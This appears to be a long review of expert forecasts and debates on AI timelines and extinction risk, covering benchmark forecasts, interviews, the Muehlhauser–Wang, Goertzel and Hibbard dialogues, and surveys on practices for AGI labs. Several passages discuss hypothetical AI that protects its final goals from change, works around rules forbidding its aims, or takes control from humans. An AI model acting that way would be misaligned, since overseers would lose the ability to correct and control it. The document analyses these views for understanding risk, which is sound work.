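On the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, the median expert forecast a score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, five years earlier than forecast. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. With so few problems, the margin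 of error on GPT-5.2's score runs from about 12% to 62%. Todd gives a best score of 53% by the end of 2025, so it seems safe to conclude that the experts underestimated the pace of progress, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

Some of the most closely watched forecasts concern the time horizons that METR measures. METR gives a model many tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%. Task length means the time the person needs, and the model may need far less. The 50% horizon is always longer than the 80% horizon, so it can't be used to check a forecast of the 80% horizon.

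In spring 2026 the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median LEAP expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth that the panel expected in 2026 had already happened, with more than seven months of the year left.

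The experts' longer forecast looks even more doubtful. They gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The median expert allowed about eight months for growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours but three or four years for growth from 3.4 to 8 hours, although each is a little over one doubling. Unless the two medians come from very different people, the experts expected progress on this measure to slow to about a quarter of its pace, or less, after 2026.

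### Who was furthest out

Todd compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though only slightly, and Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to eighteen months. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

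Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, also scored his own forecasts. Three of the five fell inside the range he had given, and two were much too slow. He says he did not know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027.

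Todd made the comparison in October, but many of the forecasts were for December. This biases the comparison toward finding forecasts too low, because a forecast that has already been exceeded is certainly too low, while one that looks too high could still prove correct. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may have been too high.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a much worse picture of prominent people's forecasts. Of the five predictions it counts as settled, four failed. Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's older prediction that radiologists would become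 obsolete. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be the boldest, and it counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a failure. Todd asked how late the predictions were, so both assessments can be right.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also found that events were running behind their own 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to 75% in a July update. But the scenario underestimated how much AI companies would earn. It had the largest one earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, by Todd's account, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

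### Do errors on benchmarks carry over?

If forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, their dates for AGI may also be too late. Both kinds of forecast depend on assumptions about how fast AI improves, and anyone who expected a score of 75% on FrontierMath in 2030 now knows that some of those assumptions were wrong. The LEAP experts' median forecast of 2050 for AGI comes from April and May 2026, before AI's biggest successes in mathematics. Revenue also suggests that the AGI dates may be too late, because customers pay for useful work rather than test scores.

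Others doubt that benchmarks measure progress toward AGI at all. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who expects AGI soon, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued for timelines of several decades. Someone with Erdil's view can forecast rapid gains on every test and still expect AGI late. Benchmark tasks tend to be tidy, with quick feedback and one thing to do at a time, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code. In the 2025 survey, forecasts by people who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than forecasts by those who expected it later. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

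Both arguments have some force, but the evidence from 2026 favors the first more than the evidence from 2025 did. Solving an open problem is much closer to research than passing a test with known answers. But mathematics is unusually easy to check, and success there is weaker evidence about jobs that depend on physical skill or judging what a client wants. A reader could therefore reasonably move the date for AI that does research much earlier, and the date for full automation of labor by much less.

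The link between accuracy and views is weaker for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the XPT's short-term questions and views on long-term risk. More accurate forecasters did not consistently rate the risk higher or lower than others did, which doesn't prove that the risk itself is high or low. The test also mixed questions about AI with ones about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so it could have missed a link that exists only for AI.

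Another reason is arithmetical. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of existing by 2100 and a 10% chance of causing extinction if it does puts the risk of extinction at 5%. Raising the first figure to 90% raises that risk to 9%. But the skeptics in the institute's adversarial collaboration already gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. Faster progress can hardly raise that number, so they could admit that they had been wrong about benchmarks and still reject every alarming conclusion about extinction.

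On the other hand, faster progress may leave less time to make AI safe. LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. If those were the only two possibilities, someone who raised their estimate of the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 75% would double their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, from 4% to 8%. This assumes that the speed itself causes the added risk.

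Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, adds that a forecast of extinction needs separate arguments that AI will have dangerous capabilities by 2030, that someone will deploy them, that they will defeat every safeguard and that they will then kill everyone. Since these steps may be linked, multiplying guessed probabilities for each can mislead. Benchmarks provide evidence mainly about the first step.

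### Changes of mind in 2026

The AI Futures Project has published several changes to its forecasts this year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. One reason for the change was that Kokotajlo now thought such a system would need an 80% time horizon of one year rather than three.

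That judgment strongly influenced the date but had little to support it, as the project more or less accepted in August. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and called this a huge weakness. They began using estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, and their dates barely changed.

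Then in November the dates moved much closer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all think that if nobody deliberately slows development, 2027 will probably bring a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of this before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

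Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The project converts this into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI, which fits taking 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale (2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74). Even its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. But METR would not have been surprised if overall progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, which the same conversion turns into AI speedups of 1.2 to 2.4. A speedup near the bottom of that range would be much less surprising.

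The project also tried several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Some of them rest on the same reports from company staff about how much AI helps them, so their agreement counts for less. The update is a serious reading of new evidence by professional forecasters, but it depends heavily on one uncertain measurement.

Three days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced shorter timelines in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026). Patel had once observed that AI was becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predicted, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predicted. Earlier in 2026 Patel would still have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every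 field by 2030, and cites AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason.

Erdil still forecasts a later date. In a debate of November 27, which Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Patel's 2030 forecast is not directly comparable with Erdil's 2040 median, because it is for AI matching the best experts rather than automating all work.

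Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, when *Tetlock Among the Machines* appeared, de Neufville (2026) thought they were close. AI agents then held five of the top ten places in a major forecasting contest. De Neufville works with a company that builds such agents, but the contest's leaderboard is public.

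New evidence doesn't always favor the earliest dates. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt looked back at a case for very fast progress that would have put METR's 50% horizon at eight hours by then. He found that the horizon had not reached that length. It was doubling about every 135 days, which was faster than the historical 210 days, but not dramatically so.

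### The September warnings

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, note that OpenAI's leaders had said days earlier that AI was entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase.

Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collects the replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, called Coxon's view common among her peers and saw no viable scientific plan for the risks of self-improving AI. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI had no estimate of the probability of literal extinction but thought humanity would need luck to avoid all the bad outcomes. Geoffrey Hinton told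 the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate for extinction.

Hubinger's figure is far from the median expert forecast in LEAP, which gave a 2% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. That outcome is milder than the one Hubinger forecast, and its deadline is much later.

Most of these people said in public what they had apparently believed for some time, and did not say they had changed their minds. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, is a partial exception. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His claim is about loss of control rather than extinction, and it does not include a number.

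These people, from Kokotajlo to Christiano, are not a representative sample of the field. Their views are known because they chose to publish them, and a researcher whose forecast stayed the same all year had little reason to write a post about it. Most of those who answered Coxon agreed, and many worked at the same company. Coxon may be right about what "the people building AI" believe, but confirming it would require polling them.

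Polls and other experts give a more varied picture. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Someone could hold that preference at almost any estimate of extinction risk. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall found security experts who thought the incidents recorded so far justified tighter oversight but not panic.

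## Interviews and written dialogues, and what they say on human enhancement

A forecast or public warning gives a researcher's conclusion, but an interview or written dialogue can also show the reasoning behind it, including what the researcher means by AGI, which step of an argument they reject and what they would concede.

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, told an interviewer that human-level AI had a 90% chance of becoming superhuman within five years, but that badly made AI had only a 0.01% chance of wiping out humanity this century. His accompanying comments explain much of the apparent conflict between these estimates. He replaced "human-level intelligence" with a test of employment, which AI would pass when it could do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people, and he judged superhuman intelligence by the same test. A machine could therefore be better than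 people at most jobs and still be unable to outwit all of humanity.

### Alexander Kruel's interviews by email

Alexander Kruel, the interviewer, began emailing researchers in 2011 to find out how academics saw the risks of AI. Kruel wrote to people with many citations, people who turned up in searches for technical terms, and people suggested by readers of the online forum LessWrong. Marvin Minsky, the first person Kruel contacted, never replied.

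*XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reprints the email and the last version of the questions. Kruel asked when AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, how much harder it would then be to build something substantially better, and whether AI would ever overwhelmingly outperform people at academic research. Three more questions about danger covered the chance that such an AI would make itself vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years, the importance of studying the risks first, and the chance of human extinction within a century.

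According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), 37 experts took part and 20 gave full numerical answers about timing. Their median years were 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. Individual answers varied enormously.

| | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Loosemore | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
| Shane Legg | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 |
| Laurent Orseau | 2017 | 2032 | 2100 |
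| Nils Nilsson | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
| Brandon Rohrer | 2032 | 2052 | 2072 |
| Kevin Korb | 2050 | 2200 | 2500 |

Loosemore's date for a 90% chance of such AI was 25 years earlier than Korb's date for a 10% chance. But not everyone answered the same question. Kruel first asked about "roughly human-level machine intelligence", then switched to the list of four fields after readers pointed out that the phrase was confusing people, so the medians mix at least two definitions. He also told everyone to assume that no catastrophe would halt progress and that politics and the economy would develop well. Korb called these assumptions unrealistic, so the dates are probably earlier than the ones people would have given without them.

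Kruel asked how likely human extinction was if someone built AI "badly", which he defined as an AGI that could modify itself and that nobody had proved safe. Most answers were still low. Rohrer said less than 1%, Peter Gacs said near 1%, and Pat Hayes said, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." But Michael Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance and thought they would survive only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them.

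Hayes defended an estimate of zero by arguing that a machine that learns becomes better informed but no more intelligent, and that it would have no lust for power unless people deliberately built that in. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century and put the chance of extinction within a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". But Legg doubted that anyone could do much abstract work on safety beforehand, because nobody yet understood what they were trying to make safe. A survey that recorded only the level of risk would have missed this doubt.

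Some refusals were also informative. One researcher's company did not allow staff to take part, another researcher, a roboticist, avoided speculation, and a third felt too poorly informed to comment publicly but added, "Of course in private in a bar I may be more forthcoming!" An ordinary survey would have recorded all three only as non-respondents.

Kruel's sample leaned toward people who wanted to build AGI. Of the 27 interviewees whose forecasts were detailed enough for a larger collection, AI Impacts classes ten as AGI researchers. The series is therefore more useful as a record of the interviewees' reasoning than as a poll.

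### Six statements and one argument

Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University, told Kruel that it made little sense to talk about "probability" here. Wang explained this reluctance at more length in an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. Muehlhauser and Wang (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, wrote to each other for two weeks in April 2012. Muehlhauser began with six statements, which in slightly shortened form were:

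1. Involuntary death is bad, and the right technology can prevent it.
2. Humans can be enhanced by merging with technology.
3. Humanity is on a risky course, because powerful technologies can destroy us, people are often stupid, and we are unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily.
4. AGI is likely this century.
5. AGI will greatly transform the world, and could be an existential risk or the best thing that ever happens to us.
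6. It will take careful effort to make AGI turn out well.

Wang accepted all six, "depending on what is meant by 'AGI'". The first three don't mention AGI, and neither participant raised them again. The participants turned out to interpret the other three differently.

Wang defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to an environment with too little knowledge and too few resources, and an AGI as a computer system that works on roughly the same principles as the human mind. Its abilities would depend on its experience, so a newly built one might be as incapable as a baby. Muehlhauser used "AGI" to mean a system at least as good as humans at using resources to achieve goals in virtually every domain. Both could therefore agree that "AGI is likely this century" while expecting quite different machines.

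Muehlhauser concluded from the shared statements that if AGI may destroy humanity and is likely to arrive this century, people should speed up safety research and slow down capabilities research, so that the first superhuman AGI is safe. Wang rejected this for four reasons.

First, Wang objected that the recommendation assumed a speculative kind of AGI that he thought nobody would ever build. Muehlhauser replied that the Institute's definition was broader than Wang's and included it. Wang answered that a broad definition doesn't help if the conclusions come from only one kind of system. Much of the Institute's reasoning concerned AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power, which Wang did not consider intelligent because its resources are never scarce. Muehlhauser asked whether Wang really believed that humans were close to the upper limit of the ability to achieve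 goals, but Wang did not answer.

Wang's second reason was that only research could show which kind of AGI was possible, and that banning research because of imaginary risks is as harmful as doing risky research. Muehlhauser asked whether scientists should also make bird flu deadlier to learn how to make it safer. Wang did not address the comparison, but replied that nobody yet had the evidence to justify asking others to slow down.

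Third, Wang thought an AGI's behavior would depend mainly on its education. He said designers could not guarantee a safe AI, just as parents could not guarantee a "safe baby" who would never become a criminal. Muehlhauser was not sure they disagreed, since the most promising approach the Institute knew of also involved an AI that learned human values.

The fourth objection was that "Friendly AI", the Institute's program for building AI with reliably good goals, had serious conceptual problems. Muehlhauser agreed, saying that Friendly AI might be incoherent and that "it looks impossible right now", but that it might also be the only way to secure a good future.

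Wang and Muehlhauser disagreed mainly about whether an AGI's goals would stay the same. Wang argued that an adaptive system keeps deriving new goals from its beliefs and experience, and that these can come to outweigh the ones its designers gave it. Muehlhauser accepted this for instrumental goals, which serve some further purpose, but not for final goals. He argued that an agent is less likely to achieve a final goal if it later drops that goal, so it has a reason to protect its final goals from change.

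They also disagreed about the order of research. Wang thought that nobody could make AGI safe before knowing how to build it, and that people would learn most of what they needed by raising "baby AGIs". Muehlhauser pointed to a list of open problems that don't require an AGI to work on, such as working out what humans actually want. Wang then ended the exchange, saying that they had made their beliefs clear and that trying to convince each other would be an inefficient use of their time.

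Wang and Muehlhauser agreed that people knew too little about AGI safety to be sure of anything. Wang concluded that researchers should study everything, while Muehlhauser concluded that they should study safety first. One reader pointed out that Wang's case is one-sided. If nobody can design an AGI to be safe, that is a reason not to rely on safety research, but it isn't a reason to go ahead with AGI. Another reader replied that most children grow up to be ordinary people, not supervillains, but a third asked how dangerous an ordinary person would be with superhuman power.

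### Three people who accepted the same list

Muehlhauser had first agreed on the six statements with Ben Goertzel, who led OpenCog, a project to build AGI. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) soon turned to what Goertzel called the Institute's "Scary Idea", which holds that an AGI not based on a rigorous theory of friendliness is almost certain to kill everyone. Goertzel complained that people at the Institute asserted this confidently but, when challenged, claimed only that the risk is above zero.

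One of their arguments was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly. Goertzel replied that nobody plans to build a random mind. He said OpenCog would have goals that looked benevolent and a design roughly like the human mind, and that people would bring it up in a caring way. Muehlhauser conceded that although the Scary Idea was a common view at the Institute, nobody had published a clear, formal and satisfactory argument for it. Goertzel promised to give up the work if someone produced a rational argument that it would probably destroy humanity.

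*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) covers Nick Bostrom's version of the argument. Bostrom's first premise is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Goertzel granted that this might be true but thought it irrelevant, because in practice a superintelligence would be very unlikely to keep a goal as stupid as calculating the digits of pi. Bostrom's second premise is instrumental convergence. Goertzel accepted that some intermediate aims would be useful to agents with a wide range of goals, but denied that the AIs people actually build would therefore pursue them. He thought that would follow if AIs arose through something like natural selection, but not if engineers designed them carefully.

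Muehlhauser answered that planning makes a system intelligent, so an intelligent system will find useful intermediate aims and work around any rules that forbid them. This is a strong reply if AGI is essentially a planner with a fixed goal. Goertzel doubted that any real AGI would be like that, because pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing power and much of a mind's behavior comes from other processes. So both AGI builders rejected the assumption that an AGI has a stable final goal that one can consider separately from the rest of the system.

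Goertzel ended by saying that both sides had strong intuitions and much weaker arguments. He could "fully rationally argue for" only the claim that OpenCog might plausibly reach human level and might turn out benevolent. He added that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, while stopping someone else's takes either an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This is a fair description of politics, but it doesn't show that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to stop a project that could harm everyone.

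Bill Hibbard, a retired computer scientist from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, accepted the six statements after small edits. His own objection, in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), was that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn what humans value. Muehlhauser replied that being able to learn human values is not the same as being motivated to act on them. Hibbard was more worried about an AI that knows exactly what its rich and powerful owners want and dominates everyone else on their behalf.

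Three people could accept the same list and still disagree about what to work on. Wang wanted research into how to build and educate AGI, Goertzel wanted to build it, and Hibbard wanted a political movement to ensure it benefits everyone. If a survey had asked them only whether AGI is a potential existential risk, all three would have given the same answer.

### Later interviews

More recent interviewers have mostly used semi-structured interviews, which start from a common list of questions but leave room to follow up. Vael Gates interviewed 11 AI researchers by video for 40 to 60 minutes each. Six of them had papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. Gates contacted the researchers by cold email, paid them, presented reasons to worry about long-term risks from AI, and published anonymized transcripts. This method is good for collecting objections, because people have to respond to an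 argument, but it doesn't reliably show how common each objection is. Some people may also agree with the interviewer's argument out of politeness.

Other projects have chosen people partly for their views. AI Impacts interviewed researchers about the evidence for AI risk, and acknowledges that all of them were already concerned about the risk and worked at least part of the time on reducing it, which gave them an incentive to see the evidence as strong. It also spoke with four researchers who expected AI safety problems to be solved "by default". Neither set of interviews shows how opinion in the field divides, but each is useful for finding the best arguments for its side.

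*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports 17 interviews with AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But the interviewer heard more opposition to such views than expected, and concluded that the field is more divided than outsiders may think.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is a more recent interview study about AI that contributes meaningfully to developing the most advanced models. Severin Field, who also ran the survey of 111 experts on existential risk, and two colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics (including five PhD students), and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

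Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They usually had no single disaster in mind. In 18 interviews, people described automated research as making every other risk worse, and in 17 they feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. Six interviewees worried that whoever automated research first would gain a lead nobody else could close.

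Sixteen of the 25 people also expressed doubts about explosive growth. At least 11 of them must be among the 20, since 20 and 16 add up to 36, so the 20 should not all be counted as predicting an intelligence explosion, in which AI builds ever better AI at an accelerating pace. Someone can think that growth will run into limits, such as a shortage of computing power, and still fear that AI will overwhelm regulators before it reaches them.

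Most interviewees expected AI to get better at programming, then to take over parts of research, and finally to run whole research projects. They disagreed about whether there were obstacles to this progress. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out experiments and having good ideas, and often thought that ideas would be harder to automate. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, because a machine can easily produce ideas in bulk. One company researcher estimated that AI would be able to complete a 40-hour task in the spring of 2027, if the length of the tasks it can complete doubled every four months and 40 hours was about five doublings away.

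Field and colleagues also asked about "red lines", limits that should trigger a strong response from governments or developers if AI crosses them. Opinion on these was split. A precise limit, such as a test score, is easy to enforce but may have little to do with the danger, while a limit such as "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is hard to measure. Almost everyone favored making companies more open about what they are doing, and five clearly preferred this to fixed limits.

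Some of the study's summary claims are stronger than its detailed findings. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies to keep their best research systems increasingly to themselves. But in the breakdown of the 20 with a clear opinion, ten expected this, four expected public release and six thought it would depend. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), an essay on the same interviews, also says the researchers do not disagree about whether recursive improvement is possible, but according to the paper, two of them clearly dismissed the idea.

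The 80% who saw a severe risk represent only the interviewees, not AI researchers in general. Seven interviewees had published on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten were recruited through other interviewees or contacts from an AI safety training program. Field alone devised the categories for the answers, and an AI model sorted the interviewees' positions for the charts. Field and colleagues don't claim to have measured a consensus.

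### Laboratories and universities

The clearest division in Field's interviews was between the leading AI companies and the universities. Company researchers mostly thought that steady improvement would be enough to automate AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Everyone interviewed at the companies had thought about this possibility and described regular discussions of it, which their leaders encouraged. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers even think about the problem, and another interviewee said that an academic who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

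Field lists three explanations that interviewees gave for the split. People who believe in the technology leave universities to work on it, company researchers have watched progress exceed expectations from the inside, and companies have an incentive to exaggerate for their investors. These resemble the explanations of why AGI researchers expect AGI sooner than others do, and they are just as hard to tell apart. The interviews also suggest that academics may face social disapproval for taking the subject seriously, a cause that a survey of dates would miss. One professor said that in academia, someone who isn't criticizing seems not to know enough.

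If that is right, some academics may be less skeptical in private than in public. Researchers at companies whose leaders constantly talk about self-improving AI could be more skeptical in private, since doubts may be unwelcome there. Anonymous interviews reduce both pressures, though people who have spent years in either place may have come to share their colleagues' beliefs. With seven current company researchers and nine academics, the study can describe the division but can't measure how wide it is.

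The division may also be partly regional. A professor in China told Field and colleagues that people there mostly think an intelligence explosion is far off or impossible, and that Chinese companies care more about making money from applications. Several Europeans reported similar skepticism. These are a few people's impressions of their peers, which Field and colleagues call speculative.

### Human enhancement

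Muehlhauser's second statement, that humans can be enhanced by merging with technology, is one of the few claims about enhancement that AI researchers have explicitly accepted. It is a weak claim, with no date, no size for the improvement, and no position on whether anyone should pursue it. Someone could agree because of hearing implants or because they expect people to become superintelligent. Goertzel meant something ambitious. According to *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (2011), he chaired Humanity+, an organization that promotes human enhancement, and in the dialogue with Muehlhauser he hoped that science would raise human IQs "by orders of magnitude".

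Some researchers see one form of enhancement, brain emulation, as a route to machine intelligence. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, it appealed to almost half of the AGI conference group but to none of the most-cited authors. It is attractive because the brain is the one general intelligence known to work, so engineers might be able to copy it without first understanding it. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Kruel that an artificial brain would resemble ours only if it went through a very similar evolutionary history. This is a good objection to growing such a brain from scratch, but a weaker one to copying an existing brain. The more practical difficulty is recording a brain in enough detail for the copy to work.

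Korb expected runaway improvement to follow if AGI comes from breakthroughs in design, but thought there might be no such takeoff if it comes from mimicking very fine recordings (presumably of brains). An emulation could still run faster than a brain. Loosemore thought that any human-level AI would soon surpass people because engineers could simply speed up its hardware.

Others see enhancement as a way for people to keep up with AI. Bentley thought people were much more likely to become "cyborgs", completely reliant on built-in technology, than to be threatened by computers from outside. Bentley wrote that computers "will be a part of us". On this view, humans and machines would not compete, because there would be no clear line between them.

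The main objection is that the human may limit what the combination can do. One of the professors in Field's study expected that once AI could do research on its own, "the human will become the bottleneck", and that companies would do everything they could to remove people from the process. A brain implant might let someone give instructions faster, but their neurons would still be slower than a chip. If AI works better without a person, competition will favor the AI alone. People can also rely completely on a technology without controlling it.

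A third view is that people should pursue enhancement before anyone builds superintelligence. A researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who was more worried about AI than most colleagues, recommended pushing for whole brain emulation while also exploring limited kinds of AI, such as systems that only answer questions. A reader wondered whether the plan was for emulated people to work out how to build safe AI. Such a plan is appealing because an emulated person would start with human values, which nobody knows how to give a machine reliably.

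Enhancement would have to arrive before AGI, which is hard to arrange. Wang, Goertzel and Hibbard all accepted that humanity is unlikely to halt technological progress voluntarily, and Hibbard thought it impossible even to slow AI down. Genetic enhancement is especially slow. A child born in 2027 with genes chosen for intelligence would turn 20 in 2047. The researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by that year, and the AI Futures Project expects superhuman AI researchers two decades earlier. Drugs or implants for adults could help sooner, but only if someone finds ones that make people much better at hard research. Work on brain emulation might bring AGI forward by teaching engineers how the brain works. Hibbard's fear of AI that serves only the rich also applies to enhancement that only the rich can buy.

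There is very little survey data on any of these views. Müller and Bostrom asked about emulation as a way to build intelligent machines, not to improve people. In 1972 Michie asked respondents whether AI would enrich human intellectual life, which is a different question from enhancement. Neither poll covered when substantial enhancement might be possible, whether it would help people keep control of AI, or whether it should come first. The agreement of the three people who accepted Muehlhauser's statement is no substitute for survey data, since one led an organization devoted to the idea and none had to defend it.

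## Surveys that ask for agreement with a statement

Muehlhauser's six statements worked like a very small survey, in which three people could accept or reject each one. In larger surveys of this kind, experts rate each of the organizers' statements on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Rating a statement takes less effort than making a forecast, and it suits questions that a date or probability can't answer, such as what AI companies ought to do.

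### Where to draw the line

The organizers have to choose a threshold for calling a result a consensus, such as half or three-quarters of the respondents, and decide which answers count toward it. Suppose 100 experts rate a proposal to station government inspectors at AI companies. Twenty-four strongly agree, 28 somewhat agree, 14 neither agree nor disagree, 9 somewhat disagree, 5 strongly disagree and 20 say they don't know.

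| How the organizers count | Share who agree |
|---|---|
| Only "strongly agree" | 24 of 100 (24%) |
| "Strongly" and "somewhat" together | 52 of 100 (52%) |
| The same, leaving out "don't know" | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| The same, leaving out "neither" as well | 52 of 66 (79%) |

Only the last method produces a consensus with a threshold of 75%, but all except the first do with a threshold of 50%. Leaving out "don't know" is reasonable if those 20 people had no opinion because they had never thought about inspectors, but misleading if they had thought hard about the proposal and couldn't decide. Organizers should publish the threshold before they see the answers, because afterward they can often find one that gives the result they hoped for.

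Many surveys also report an average score, on a scale from 2 for "strongly agree" to −2 for "strongly disagree". The inspectors' average would be about 0.7, excluding "don't know" answers. Averages can hide a split, since an average of 1 could mean that everyone somewhat agrees, or that three-quarters strongly agree and a quarter strongly disagree.

### Fifty practices for AGI labs

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is the best-known survey of this kind on AI safety. The researchers invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, and 51 of the experts responded (55%). The term covered companies that aim to build AGI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and others doing similar research, such as Microsoft and Meta. Thirty of the statements were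 mandatory and 20 were optional. The survey ran from April 26 to May 8, 2023, and the median respondent took 11 minutes.

A majority of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed with 49 of the 50 practices, and a majority strongly agreed with 28. On average, 85% agreed with a practice and fewer than 5% disagreed. Seven practices each had agreement from 50 of the 51 respondents (98%). These included assessing a model's risks before deployment, testing it for dangerous capabilities, and commissioning outside audits. Nobody disagreed with the first two.

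| AGI labs should... | Average score (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|
| assess risks before deploying powerful models | 1.9 |
| test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| commission outside audits of models before deployment | 1.8 |
| pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| have security that eventually matches that of intelligence agencies | 1.4 |
| register large training runs with a government body | 1.1 |
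| notify a government body before deploying powerful models | 0.9 |
| let researchers from other labs examine models before deployment | 0.7 |
| not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones | 0.6 |
| notify other labs before deploying powerful models | 0.4 |

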